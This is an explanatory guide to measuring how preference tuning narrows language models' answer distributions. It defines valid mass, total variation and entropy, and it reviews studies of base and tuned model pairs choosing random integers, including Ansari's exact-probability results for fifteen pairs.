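# How to compare a base language model with its preference-tuned sibling and estimate their distributions over valid answers

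## Base models, tuned siblings and distributions over valid answers

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by choosing one piece after another. Developers usually first train a base model to predict text from a large collection of documents. They then train it further on demonstrations, human preferences or automatically checked solutions to produce the assistant that people use. Many studies report that this further training narrows the output, so that when a question has several correct answers, the tuned model tends to return fewer of them than the base model did. The size of the narrowing depends a good deal on how it is measured, and a careless comparison can create or hide a gap between the models.

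The request "Name a prime number below 10" has four correct answers: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose that Model A answers 2 in 20% of its replies, 3 in 30%, 5 in 20% and 7 in 30%, while Model B answers 7 in 80%, 3 in 10%, and 2 and 5 in 5% each. Both models score 100% on accuracy, but if a person asks the same model twice, the two answers differ about 74% of the time with Model A and about 35% of the time with Model B.

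The difference can matter even to someone who only wants correct answers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe a geometry problem that can be solved only with coordinate methods. A model that nearly always uses the synthetic approach will fail on most attempts, while a model that varies its approach more will eventually solve the problem.

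### From pretraining to a tuned model

In pretraining, developers adjust a network's parameters so that it gives high probability to the token (a word or part of one) that comes next at each point in a document. The resulting base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on the same kind of prediction, now using prompts paired with good responses. Slocum and colleagues outline reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps. First, people compare pairs of responses and mark the better one. Next, developers train a reward model to give each response a score r, under the Bradley-Terry assumption that the probability of y being preferred to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ is the logistic function. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that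 score highly while keeping it close to a reference model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same pairs but skips the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the reference model.

### From probabilities to replies

To produce a reply, software samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. A *draw* is one complete response sampled independently for a fixed prompt. Two settings commonly affect how a draw is sampled from the model's probabilities.

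Temperature divides the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities. If each prime in the example is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares Model B's probabilities and rescales them, which raises the answer 7 from 80% to about 98%. A temperature of 2 takes square roots before rescaling, which lowers 7 to about 54%. Top-p keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.9, Model B's sampler keeps 7 and 3 and discards 2 and 5, so 2 and 5 never appear. A histogram of replies therefore describes the model and its decoder together, and a fair comparison needs *matched decoding*, under a rule that the researcher states.

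Each model also needs a prompt in a format that suits it. A tuned model is trained on a chat template, a set of special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has usually not been trained on that format and does better with a text to continue, such as two solved examples followed by a third question. A tuned model may also open with a courtesy before the answer. Researchers can prevent this with a *prefill*, text that they place at the start of the reply so that the answer begins at a fixed position.

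### Valid mass, answer distribution and distance

Real models, base models above all, also give replies that answer nothing. Let P(a) be the total probability of all the responses that a stated rule counts as answer a. The rule has to settle, for instance, whether "7", "seven" and "7, because it has no divisors" are one answer. Two quantities follow, and Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, a study of how models choose random numbers, reports both for every condition:

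M = Σ P(a), summed over the valid answers

q(a) = P(a) / M

M, the *valid mass*, is the probability that the model gives any valid answer. On a single prompt, M equals the model's long-run accuracy, so accuracy doesn't measure how the model spreads probability across the valid answers. That spread is described by q, the *answer distribution*, which gives the probability of each valid answer given that the response is valid.

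To compare two answer distributions, take the total variation distance (TV):

TV(q₁, q₂) = ½ Σ |q₁(a) − q₂(a)|

It is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn q₁ into q₂: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they have no answer in common. Entropy describes one distribution at a time:

H(q) = − Σ q(a) log q(a)

Entropy is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one answer has all the probability and log N when N answers are equally likely. The exponential of entropy is easier to picture because it is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same entropy.

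Suppose Model A is a base model that rambles instead of answering in one reply out of five, and Model B is its tuned sibling, which always answers.

| | Model A: P(a) | Model A: q(a) | Model B: P(a) and q(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Valid mass | 0.80 | | 1.00 |
| Entropy of q, in nats | | 1.37 | 0.71 |
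| Equally likely answers | | 3.9 | 2.0 |

The TV between the two answer distributions is ½(0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.50) = 0.50. Tuning has raised the total probability of valid answers by 0.20 and, separately, shifted half of the probability within the distribution over valid answers. A measure that pools all responses, including rambling ones, would mix these two effects and could even count the base model's failures as diversity.

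A very small valid mass makes q an unreliable description of the model. If only one reply in ten thousand is valid, q is a ratio of two tiny numbers and describes almost none of the model's behavior. Ansari drops such cases and requires a valid mass of at least 0.10 for the main comparisons.

### Why preference tuning should concentrate the answers

The last step of RLHF maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

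Here π is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for the model's distribution over responses, and π₀ is the reference policy, usually the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), which grows as π moves away from π₀. A larger β penalizes this divergence more heavily.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short proof of what the best policy looks like. Fix the prompt, add a multiplier λ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

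r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

So the optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) adds that this optimum is unique, and that it exists whenever there are finitely many possible responses or the reward has an upper bound.

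Consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy, one of which 60% of raters prefer. Under Bradley-Terry, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4), about 0.405. With β = 0.1 the exponent is 4.05, and the odds become (0.6/0.4)¹⁰, about 58 to 1. A mild majority has turned into a 98% share. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and the result is very sensitive to where in that range a developer lands:

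| Raters who prefer the answer | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1.04 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 58 to 1 | 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | about 1 million to 1 | 2 × 10⁶⁰ to 1 |

At β = 1 the policy reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.01 the policy almost always gives the preferred answer, even if the preference is only 51%, which could easily be noise in the ratings. The reference policy still affects the odds. If it had favoured the other answer by 9 to 1, the 58 to 1 in the worked case would shrink to about 6 to 1.

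Whether overweighting the majority is a defect depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues want a model to keep real differences of opinion, but they also note that raters disagree on 37% of the comparisons in one widely used preference dataset, much of it probably noise. Where disagreement is noise, overweighting the majority cancels errors, as a majority vote does.

By this formula, tuning should not concentrate the distribution over valid answers if the reward is 1 for any valid answer and 0 for everything else. Every valid answer's probability is then multiplied by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. With β = 0.1, Model A's rambling would fall from one reply in five to about one in 88,000, and its distribution over valid answers would still be 20%, 30%, 20% and 30%. On this account, preference tuning narrows that distribution because raters like some valid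 answers better than others.

Training does not always reach the ideal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can only approximate it. When comparing two reachable policies, the objective weights a gain in valid mass 1/β times as heavily as an equal increase in divergence from the base model. At β = 0.01, an extra 0.05 of valid mass outweighs nearly 5 nats of added divergence, so a narrow policy that errs slightly less can score higher than a broad one. This prediction is qualitative, but it means that a plain valid-or-invalid reward can also narrow the range of answers.

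Researchers disagree about which term causes the loss of diversity. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward and argues that the KL term limits it. These accounts are closer than they sound, because with a fixed reward, lowering β sharpens the optimum and raising it pulls the optimum back towards the reference. For measurement, the more important limitation is that the formula covers only training with a KL term. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies Olmo 3, an open model family from the research institute Ai2 that was trained without a KL term in its reinforcement-learning stage.

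### What makes two models siblings

For this comparison, two models form a pair if one is a base model and the developers made the other by training it further. A shared brand or similar size is not enough. Names help only a little because conventions differ. Google marks its pretrained Gemma 3 checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) "-pt" and the tuned ones "-it", whereas Alibaba marks a base model "-Base" and adds no suffix to the tuned model's name. Qwen3-4B is therefore a tuned model, as Ansari points out.

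Even in a true pair, the gap between base and instruct usually reflects more than preference tuning, because most "instruct" releases combine SFT with DPO, reinforcement learning or both. Ai2 publishes a checkpoint of Olmo 3 after each stage, so researchers can measure the stages separately. In the Think line, which is trained to write out its reasoning, Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity and DPO a further 4%. A researcher who had only the first and last checkpoints might have attributed the loss to preference tuning, though almost all of it occurred during SFT. Olmo 3 also includes models that Ai2 trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code. These are tuned siblings, but they are not preference-tuned because their training included no DPO or RLHF.

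The best-known early report of narrowing misidentified both the base model and the tuning method. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher who writes as Janus asked two OpenAI models for a random integer between 0 and 100, with a prompt that ended just before the number. The model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The later text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus presented davinci as the base model and text-davinci-002 as a product of RLHF, and the post's title originally ended in "due to RLHF".

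Janus then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and added a correction at the top of the post. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), readers relayed OpenAI's explanation that the method was "FeedME", supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. OpenAI did use RLHF on the next model, text-davinci-003, and Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* makes the same distinction. Preference training may still have affected text-davinci-002 indirectly, if RLHF models wrote some of the highly rated outputs and SFT copied their behaviour. One commenter had asked Jan Leike of OpenAI which models wrote those outputs, and he answered that it was a mix of previously trained models, with few if any base models among them.

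The comparison probably also used the wrong base model, davinci. In a footnote, Janus names code-davinci-002 as the more likely parent of text-davinci-002. Code-davinci-002's number choices happened to resemble davinci's, so the observed contrast still held, but this had to be checked.

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* (2023) repeated the test with code-davinci-002 as the base. The fixation on 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the model that did have RLHF. Across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy, and on a fifth it had the lowest. According to the post, this last result is weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 seemed not to reply to that prompt with a number from 0 to 100 at all, which is a failure of valid mass. A commenter objected that entropy over the next token can stay level while whole responses converge,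 which is a good reason to define the distribution over complete answers. The commenter's example was an OpenAI model that, after too much training towards positive sentiment, ended every story at a wedding party, whatever words it used on the way.

Testing a handful of prompts on two or three models is not enough to show whether RLHF narrows answers more than SFT does. Janus's observation that text-davinci-002 was far from random still holds, but the claim about its cause does not.

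### Which pairs exist in 2026

The comparison needs both sets of weights, or at least access to both models' outputs, and many developers supply only one. The European Open Source AI Index, which rates how open model releases are, lists the base model behind each release. Its edition of 27 August 2026 includes these entries:

| Developer | Release | Base model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | OLMo | Olmo-3-1125-32B |
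| Google | Gemma | Gemma-3-27B-PT |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral-Large-3-675B-Base-2512 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.1-Base |
| Xiaomi | MiMo | MiMo-V2-Flash-Base |
| IBM | Granite | Granite-4.0-H-Small-Base |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | Apertus-70B-2509 |
| Hugging Face | SmolLM | SmolLM3-3B-Base |
| OpenAI | GPT OSS | unspecified |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | unspecified |
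| Alibaba | Qwen | unspecified |
| xAI | Grok 2 | unknown |

The last column lists the model each one was derived from, but that model's weights may not be available to download. The listed model also isn't always a base model in the sense used here. For NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron, the index lists Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which is already tuned. Where the entry is "Unspecified", the developer may still have released base versions of older or smaller models. For example, Ansari ran Qwen3-4B-Base beside its tuned sibling.

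The leading commercial assistants are unavailable for this comparison. Developers cannot download the weights of Claude or ChatGPT, as Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) notes. The article reports on Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released in October, but a comparison also needs a base checkpoint, and the article mentions none. OpenAI's *davinci-002* describes a base model that replaces the original GPT-3 base models and has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, but does not present it as the parent of any current assistant. The name can also mislead, since Scale AI used "davinci-002" for the tuned text-davinci-002. Fair comparisons therefore come mostly from open models, often small ones (the Olmo 3 checkpoints that Karouzos and colleagues tested have 7 billion parameters). Applying results from these models to the largest assistants is an extrapolation.

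### Narrow compared with what?

Calculating total variation (TV) distance requires a second distribution, and there are three common choices. The *uniform* distribution suits requests where no valid answer is preferable, such as a random number or a coin flip. It requires a complete list of the valid answers, and it makes little sense where some answers are better or more usual than others, as apple is a more usual answer than durian when someone asks for the name of a fruit.

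A *stated or human target* comes from outside the model, either from proportions requested in the prompt or from a survey of how people answer. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality in which four policies get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A model that gives the leading policy 99% of the time has a TV of 0.44 from the survey distribution. A model that picks evenly among the four also misrepresents the respondents, with a TV of 0.30.

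Comparing the tuned model's distribution with the base model's shows what preference tuning changed. This comparison doesn't assume a correct distribution, so it can't show that a change was for the worse. The base model's distribution reflects its training text, including any skew in that text.

The choice of reference distribution can change which model looks better. Model A is 0.10 from the uniform distribution and Model B is 0.55 from it, so tuning seems to have done harm. But if the prompt had asked for 7 in 70% of replies and each of the other primes in 10%, Model B would be 0.10 from the requested distribution and Model A would be 0.40 from it. The distance between the two models is 0.50 in both cases.

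## Random integers: exact answer probabilities for fifteen pairs

A request for a random integer from 1 to N is about the easiest case for comparing a base model with its tuned sibling, because the valid answers are known in advance and the uniform distribution is the natural reference. With the answers listed, Ansari computed each one's probability directly from the model, whereas earlier studies estimated it by asking the same question about a hundred times. The study covers N = 5, 10, 20, 30 and 100, and 18 lines of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Fifteen of those lines have a base model and a tuned sibling that both gave usable answers. The tuned models are ordinary instruct releases, so the differences can't be attributed to preference tuning alone.

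### From token probabilities to answer probabilities

The prompt was "Give me a random integer between 1 and [N], inclusive", with an instruction to reply with only the number. The probability of the answer n is

P(n) = Σᵥ [ Πᵢ P(vᵢ | prompt, v₍<ᵢ₎) ] × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is one way of spelling n as a sequence of tokens, vᵢ is its i-th token, and v₍<ᵢ₎ is everything before that token.

The product in brackets is the probability that the model writes this spelling, token by token. Suppose a model writes numbers one digit at a time, and its first digit is "1" with probability 0.40. After "1", it writes "7" with probability 0.50 and ends the reply with probability 0.05. After "17", it ends the reply with probability 0.98. The reply "17" then has probability 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.196, and the reply "1" has probability 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02.

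The last factor in each of those products is the stop factor, which makes P(n) the probability of one complete reply. Without it, "1" would score 0.40, because every reply from 10 to 19 also begins with "1", and the scores for all the answers could add up to more than 1. Ansari treats a reply as finished when the model produces an end-of-text token, a marker that closes a chat turn, or a single or double newline. Base models tend to end an answer line with a newline and tuned models with a closing marker, so the list has to include both. Counting newlines may overstate a tuned model's probability of stopping, because the model might have continued on the next line. Ansari did not repeat the calculation without newlines.

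The sum over v covers different spellings of n. Most tokenisers have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front, and their probabilities can differ greatly depending on how the prompt ends. Scoring only one gives wrong probabilities that look plausible, so Ansari adds the two. The sum still leaves out unusual spellings, such as "1" followed by "7" in a tokeniser that has a single token for "17". P(n) is therefore a lower bound on the probability that the model writes n, and nobody has measured how much probability is missing.

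At N = 100 the whole calculation takes at most 200 short passes through the model, which costs little more than sampling.

The sampler applies temperature to each token, not to the finished answer. For example, a model might start its reply with "7" 40% of the time and stop there. The other 60% of the time it starts with "1" and adds a second digit, with all ten digits equally likely. The answer 7 then has a probability of 0.40, and each number from 10 to 19 has 0.06. At a temperature of 0.5, the sampler squares and rescales the probabilities at each step. The probability that the first token is "7" falls to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or about 0.31, and the second digit is still evenly spread. If a researcher squared and rescaled the probabilities of the eleven finished answers instead, the result for 7 would be about 0.82, an increase when the true probability falls.

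Ansari stored the logits from each pass and used them to recalculate every step under 29 decoding settings without running the model again. The settings were every combination of seven temperatures and four truncation rules, plus greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The main results use a temperature of 1 with no truncation, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

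### Fixing the position of the answer

The formula counts only replies that begin with the number. In the normal chat format, a tuned model can begin its reply with other words. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba, the most likely first token in that format was "Sure", at 41%, and the next most likely were "Let" and "I".

Ansari's prompt for the base models gave two solved examples (a number from 1 to 7, answered 4, and one from 1 to 12, answered 9), then the real question, and ended exactly where the answer belongs. For the main comparison, Ansari prefilled the tuned model's reply with "Answer: " so that it also had to answer at a fixed position. If the tuned models had replied freely, the comparison would have mixed the effect of training with the effect of forcing an answer at that position.

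The Qwen3 models needed one more adjustment because they write out their reasoning before they answer. Under the default chat template, Qwen3-0.6B has a 0.99965 probability of starting its reply with the marker that opens a reasoning block, and the valid mass at that position is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. An exact calculation would have to add up the probabilities of the answer after every possible line of reasoning, so a study of the default mode would have to sample. Ansari closed the reasoning block in the template, so the Qwen3 results describe a mode that most users don't see.

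Prefilling fixes the position, but the prompts still differ because the base models' prompts included two worked examples and the tuned models' had none. Measuring how much of a gap comes from this difference would require running both models in both formats.

### What changed in the fifteen pairs

Each of the 15 tuned models was further from uniform than its base model. The table gives the results at N = 30. The numbers of equally likely answers are calculated from Ansari's entropy figures and would be 30 for a uniform distribution.

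| Pair | TV from uniform: base | TV from uniform: tuned | Equally likely answers: base | Equally likely answers: tuned | Favourite: base | Favourite: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 28.5 | 1.0 | 5 | 17 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 27.3 | 1.0 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 26.2 | 1.1 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 25.2 | 1.5 | 17 | 23 |
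| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 28.9 | 4.4 | 22 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 28.8 | 6.5 | 25 | 14 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 29.2 | 11.1 | 12 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 19 | 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 15.4 | 1.2 | 17 | 17 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 24.1 | 9.0 | 15 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 17 | 25 |
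| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 21.4 | 8.9 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 15.4 | 6.4 | 17 | 14 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 17 | 17 |

The smallest increase in TV was 0.115, for SmolLM2-1.7B, and the largest was 0.831, for gemma-3-4b. With 30 answers the largest possible TV is 1 − 1/30, or 0.967, so the tuned gemma-3-4b gives essentially one answer, 17. If tuning were equally likely to move a pair either way, the probability that all 15 would move in the same direction would be 2 × (½)¹⁵, or 6.1 × 10⁻⁵. This is the p-value of Ansari's sign test, but it overstates the evidence because the pairs aren't independent (eight are Qwen models).

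These figures are distances from uniform, and the distance between two siblings can be larger than the difference between their figures. Qwen3-8B's TV from uniform rises by 0.449, but its probability of answering 17 rises from 0.20 to 0.96. The TV between two distributions is at least as large as the change in any single answer's probability, so the siblings are at least 0.76 apart. Comparing only their most likely answers would have shown no change, because both models' most likely answer is 17.

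The most probable answer varies across the tuned models. At N = 30, it is 17 in seven of the 15 models, 15 in three, 14 in three, and 23 and 25 in one each. From base to tuned model, the probability of 17 rises in ten pairs and falls in five. In Qwen3-1.7B it falls from 0.178, the highest of any answer in the base model, to 0.0004, while 15 accounts for 99% of the tuned model's replies. Agreement is higher for small ranges. If a condition is one model in one of the two chat formats, 7 is the most probable answer at N = 10 in 28 of the 33 usable tuned conditions. At N = 100, the answer that most often ranks first is 42, but it does so in only 13 conditions.

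The tuned models are more alike in the numbers they avoid. Base models already gave the endpoints, 1 and N, less often than the numbers in between, at 0.30 to 0.60 of the average rate, and tuned models almost never gave them. Base models returned multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform distribution would. Tuned models rarely did, at 0.12 of the uniform share for N = 20, 0.06 for N = 30 and less than 0.01 for N = 100. The figures for N = 20 and N = 30 are each based on at most two multiples of 10.

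Such patterns would be hard to find by sampling. At N = 30, a base model that gives 1 at a third of the normal rate will give it about once in 100 draws, compared with about three times for a model without that bias. Chance alone could easily produce this difference.

Exact probabilities can still mislead when a researcher groups the answers. At N = 5, the tuned models' apparent preference for odd numbers over even ones, by a factor of 7.32, was mostly due to 3 being the favourite in 30 of the 33 tuned conditions. After removing the favourite, the endpoints and the multiples of 5, Ansari found that most tuned models preferred odd numbers only at N = 100. A similar preference for primes remains unexplained, because the only non-primes left for comparison at N = 30 are 9, 21 and 27, and a model that avoids multiples of 3 would produce the same result.

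Another set of tuned models also showed different favourites when sampled. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports 200 calls to one model for each kind of random value. The model answered 42 in 78% of calls for a number from 1 to 100 and 7 in 97% of calls for a number from 1 to 10. When told not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Five other model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. The family that favoured 1 is an exception to the endpoint avoidance that Ansari reports. That finding is a median across models and may not hold for every model or every wording of the request.

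### What the valid-mass rule removes

Ansari's lower threshold, a valid mass of 10⁻⁴, removed 1,247 of 12,325 results. The stricter threshold of 0.10 applied to all results at temperature 1 without truncation, including the paired comparison.

The stricter rule changes which model looks most uniform. The base version of Mistral-7B had a TV of 0.061 from uniform, lower than that of any model in the table. But its valid mass was only 0.027, so 97% of the time it did something other than give a bare number and stop. The base version of OLMo-2-7B had almost the same TV, 0.063, with a valid mass of 0.995. TV alone therefore doesn't show whether a model reliably answers the request.

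Low valid mass can also come from the rule for what counts as an answer. The tuned Mistral-7B, with its reply prefilled, put a high probability on a digit (0.797 on "3" at N = 5) but almost never stopped after the number. Its valid mass was therefore below 5 × 10⁻⁵, and the pair was excluded. A rule that accepted a number followed by an explanation might have included it. The tuned gemma-2-2b also failed the 0.10 threshold, with a valid mass of 0.026, although its TV from uniform had risen from 0.106 to 0.542, in line with all the others. Neither excluded pair is a known exception, but the claim that every pair became less uniform applies only to pairs that passed the filter.

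### The decoder and the hardware

To test whether the decoder could explain the narrow output in sampled studies, Ansari applied top-p at 0.95 to the exact distributions at a temperature of 1. Truncation added a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082 to the TV from uniform. Tuning had a far larger effect in most pairs, though it added only 0.115 for SmolLM2-1.7B, not much more than the largest truncation effect.

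The test covers only top-p, and temperature can have a much larger effect. For Qwen3-0.6B in the chat format without a prefill, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.7 raised the favourite's share of valid answers from 0.358 to 0.579 before any truncation.

The same model at 0.7 also produced the largest top-p effect in the study, and the effect depended on the machine. Ansari ran many of the models on two: an Nvidia graphics card using bfloat16 numbers and a Mac Mini using float16. Both formats store a number in 16 bits, but bfloat16 covers a wider range of values and float16 is more precise. Without truncation the two machines agreed closely:

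| Qwen3-0.6B, chat format, temperature 0.7 | Nvidia card, bfloat16 | Mac Mini, float16 |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite's share, no truncation | 0.579 | 0.581 |
| Favourite's share, top-p 0.95 | 0.799 | 0.683 |
| Integers that can still appear, top-p 0.95 | 5 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

Top-p either keeps a token or discards it, so a rounding difference near the cutoff can remove several answers at once. This was probably worse here because only about 15% of this model's replies were bare numbers. The 5% of probability that top-p may discard at the first token could therefore include up to a third of the valid replies.

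Over 3,715 settings that ran on both machines with random sampling, the median TV between the two versions of a distribution was 0.017, and the most likely answer was the same in 96.2% of settings. Greedy decoding gave the same result in 117 of 125 cases. In the other eight, the two leading answers were nearly tied, so rounding could determine which one the model always gave. Three Gemma 3 checkpoints returned no valid answers on the Mac Mini, and Ansari did not diagnose the cause. A researcher should therefore run both members of a pair in the same numeric format, as Ansari did for every pair in the table.

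### Checks by sampling

A mistake in the token arithmetic would affect every exact probability without leaving a trace, so Ansari checked one case against 5,000 real replies from Qwen3-0.6B, again in the chat format at a temperature of 0.7:

| | Computed | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Valid mass | 0.1504 | 0.1442 |
| Share of the favourite, 15 | 0.579 | 0.587 |
| TV from uniform | 0.7075 | 0.7280 |

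The first two differences are no larger than chance would produce. The standard error is about 0.005 for the valid mass and about 0.018 for the favourite's share, which is estimated from only about 720 valid replies. Ansari attributes the third difference to the upward bias of TV in finite samples. The comparison is good evidence that the formula works for one model and one format, but it doesn't test the other tokenisers or the base models' prompt. Ansari recommends checking at least one condition per model, which the study did not do.

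Having no sampling error also doesn't show that the results hold for other prompts or larger models. Ansari used one main prompt, in English, and tested no models above 8 billion parameters.

In an earlier study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters with four tuned siblings at each size. One sibling was Meta's Llama-Instruct. The other three came from Tulu 3, an open training recipe. One was trained with SFT, one with DPO, and one with the full recipe, which adds reinforcement learning. West and Potts asked each model for an integer from 0 to 10 and sampled until they had 1,500 valid answers.

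The base model was much closer to uniform than any of its tuned siblings at both sizes. West and Potts measured the distance from uniform with χ², the sum of the squared gaps between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. The tuned models' χ² was roughly ten or more times the base model's. The base models slightly favoured 7, while Llama-Instruct gave 7 most of the time. The SFT version was the least concentrated of the tuned models. The 70-billion-parameter models were all further from uniform than their smaller counterparts, so there is no sign that the problem disappears with size.

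West and Potts gave the base models a plain instruction with no solved examples. The two examples in Ansari's base prompt are therefore less likely to have created the even spread, particularly since both studies include the Llama-3.1-8B pair with Meta's tuning.

West and Potts also tested whether a higher temperature would close the gap. For each tuned 8-billion-parameter model, they raised the temperature, up to 3.0, until its next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The tuned models' distributions over valid answers were still less uniform than the base model's, and they conclude that the extra entropy came mostly from probability moving to invalid output.

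In one of the remaining tasks, a model wrote ten random integers in a single reply. In the others, the model played games against a program that had access to its next-move probabilities and always chose the best counter to the model's most likely move. The scores below for rock paper scissors and hide-and-seek are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| | Sequence χ², 8B | Sequence χ², 70B | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
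|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform play | | | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | 13.9 | 29.2 | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | 52.3 | 21.8 | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | 100.8 | 22.9 | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | 129.1 | 18.3 | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | 115.1 | 43.6 | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

The base model has the best score in every game. In the sequence task, however, three of the tuned 70-billion-parameter models had more even totals than the base model because they avoided repeats. Ten random picks from eleven numbers usually contain about three repeats, and only about one set in 650 has none, but the most common result for every tuned model was no repeats. Asking for ten answers in one reply therefore measures something different from ten independent draws, and here it would have reversed the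 ranking of some siblings.

West and Potts also held four small poetry contests between the base model and two tuned siblings at the larger size. Human judges chose a base-model poem as the most original in every contest, but never as the most pleasant. Each contest had only five poems per model, so this evidence is weaker than the number and game results.

### When full enumeration is impractical

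The program in those games estimated the model's next move from the first token alone, which is fast but can be inaccurate when an answer has several tokens. Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026) use a more careful version of this estimate in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*. They aim to adjust a model so that it gives each answer to a question as often as people do. For example, the target for "Name a fruit that you can buy dried" is about a third each for grape, banana and apricot.

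Their readout has K listed answers and one category, "other", for everything else. It takes the model's K most likely first tokens and finds those that begin a listed answer. It then checks whether the model's top choice at each later position would complete that answer. If so, the answer receives the full probability of its first token, and otherwise it receives zero. All remaining probability goes to "other". When the list contains every valid answer, the share outside "other" estimates valid mass. Otherwise, "other" mixes unlisted valid answers with replies that don't answer the question.

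The readout gives an answer the full probability of its first token if the later tokens pass the check, and zero if they don't. If "ice" has a probability of 0.30 and "cream" follows it with a probability of 0.6, the model writes "ice cream" about 18% of the time, but the readout gives 0.30. If "cream" instead has a probability of 0.4 and another word has 0.5, the true probability of "ice cream" is 0.12, but the readout gives zero. The method also can't separate answers that share a first token, such as "red car" and "red bus".

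Qiu and colleagues tested the readout on six edited models, with 1,000 questions per model and 100 sampled replies per question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' agreement with the human proportions differed by no more than 0.024 between the readout and sampling. However, the editing had trained those models to complete the listed answers, as the readout assumes. For the three text-only models before editing, one test gave scores of 0.07, 0.11 and 0.17 with the readout, but 0.00, 0.00 and 0.02 when Qiu and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens, including the end of the reply. A comparison of base and tuned models is closer to the unedited case, so it should use the full product wherever the answers are short enough to list.

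Some sets of valid outputs are far too large to list. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model reproduces a passage from its training data almost word for word. For a passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, more than a trillion sequences differ from the original in at most two tokens. Sampling also takes many draws when the total probability of the valid outputs is low. If the total is 0.01, about 300 draws are needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one such output. Reliably estimating a total of 0.001 takes about 100,000 draws.

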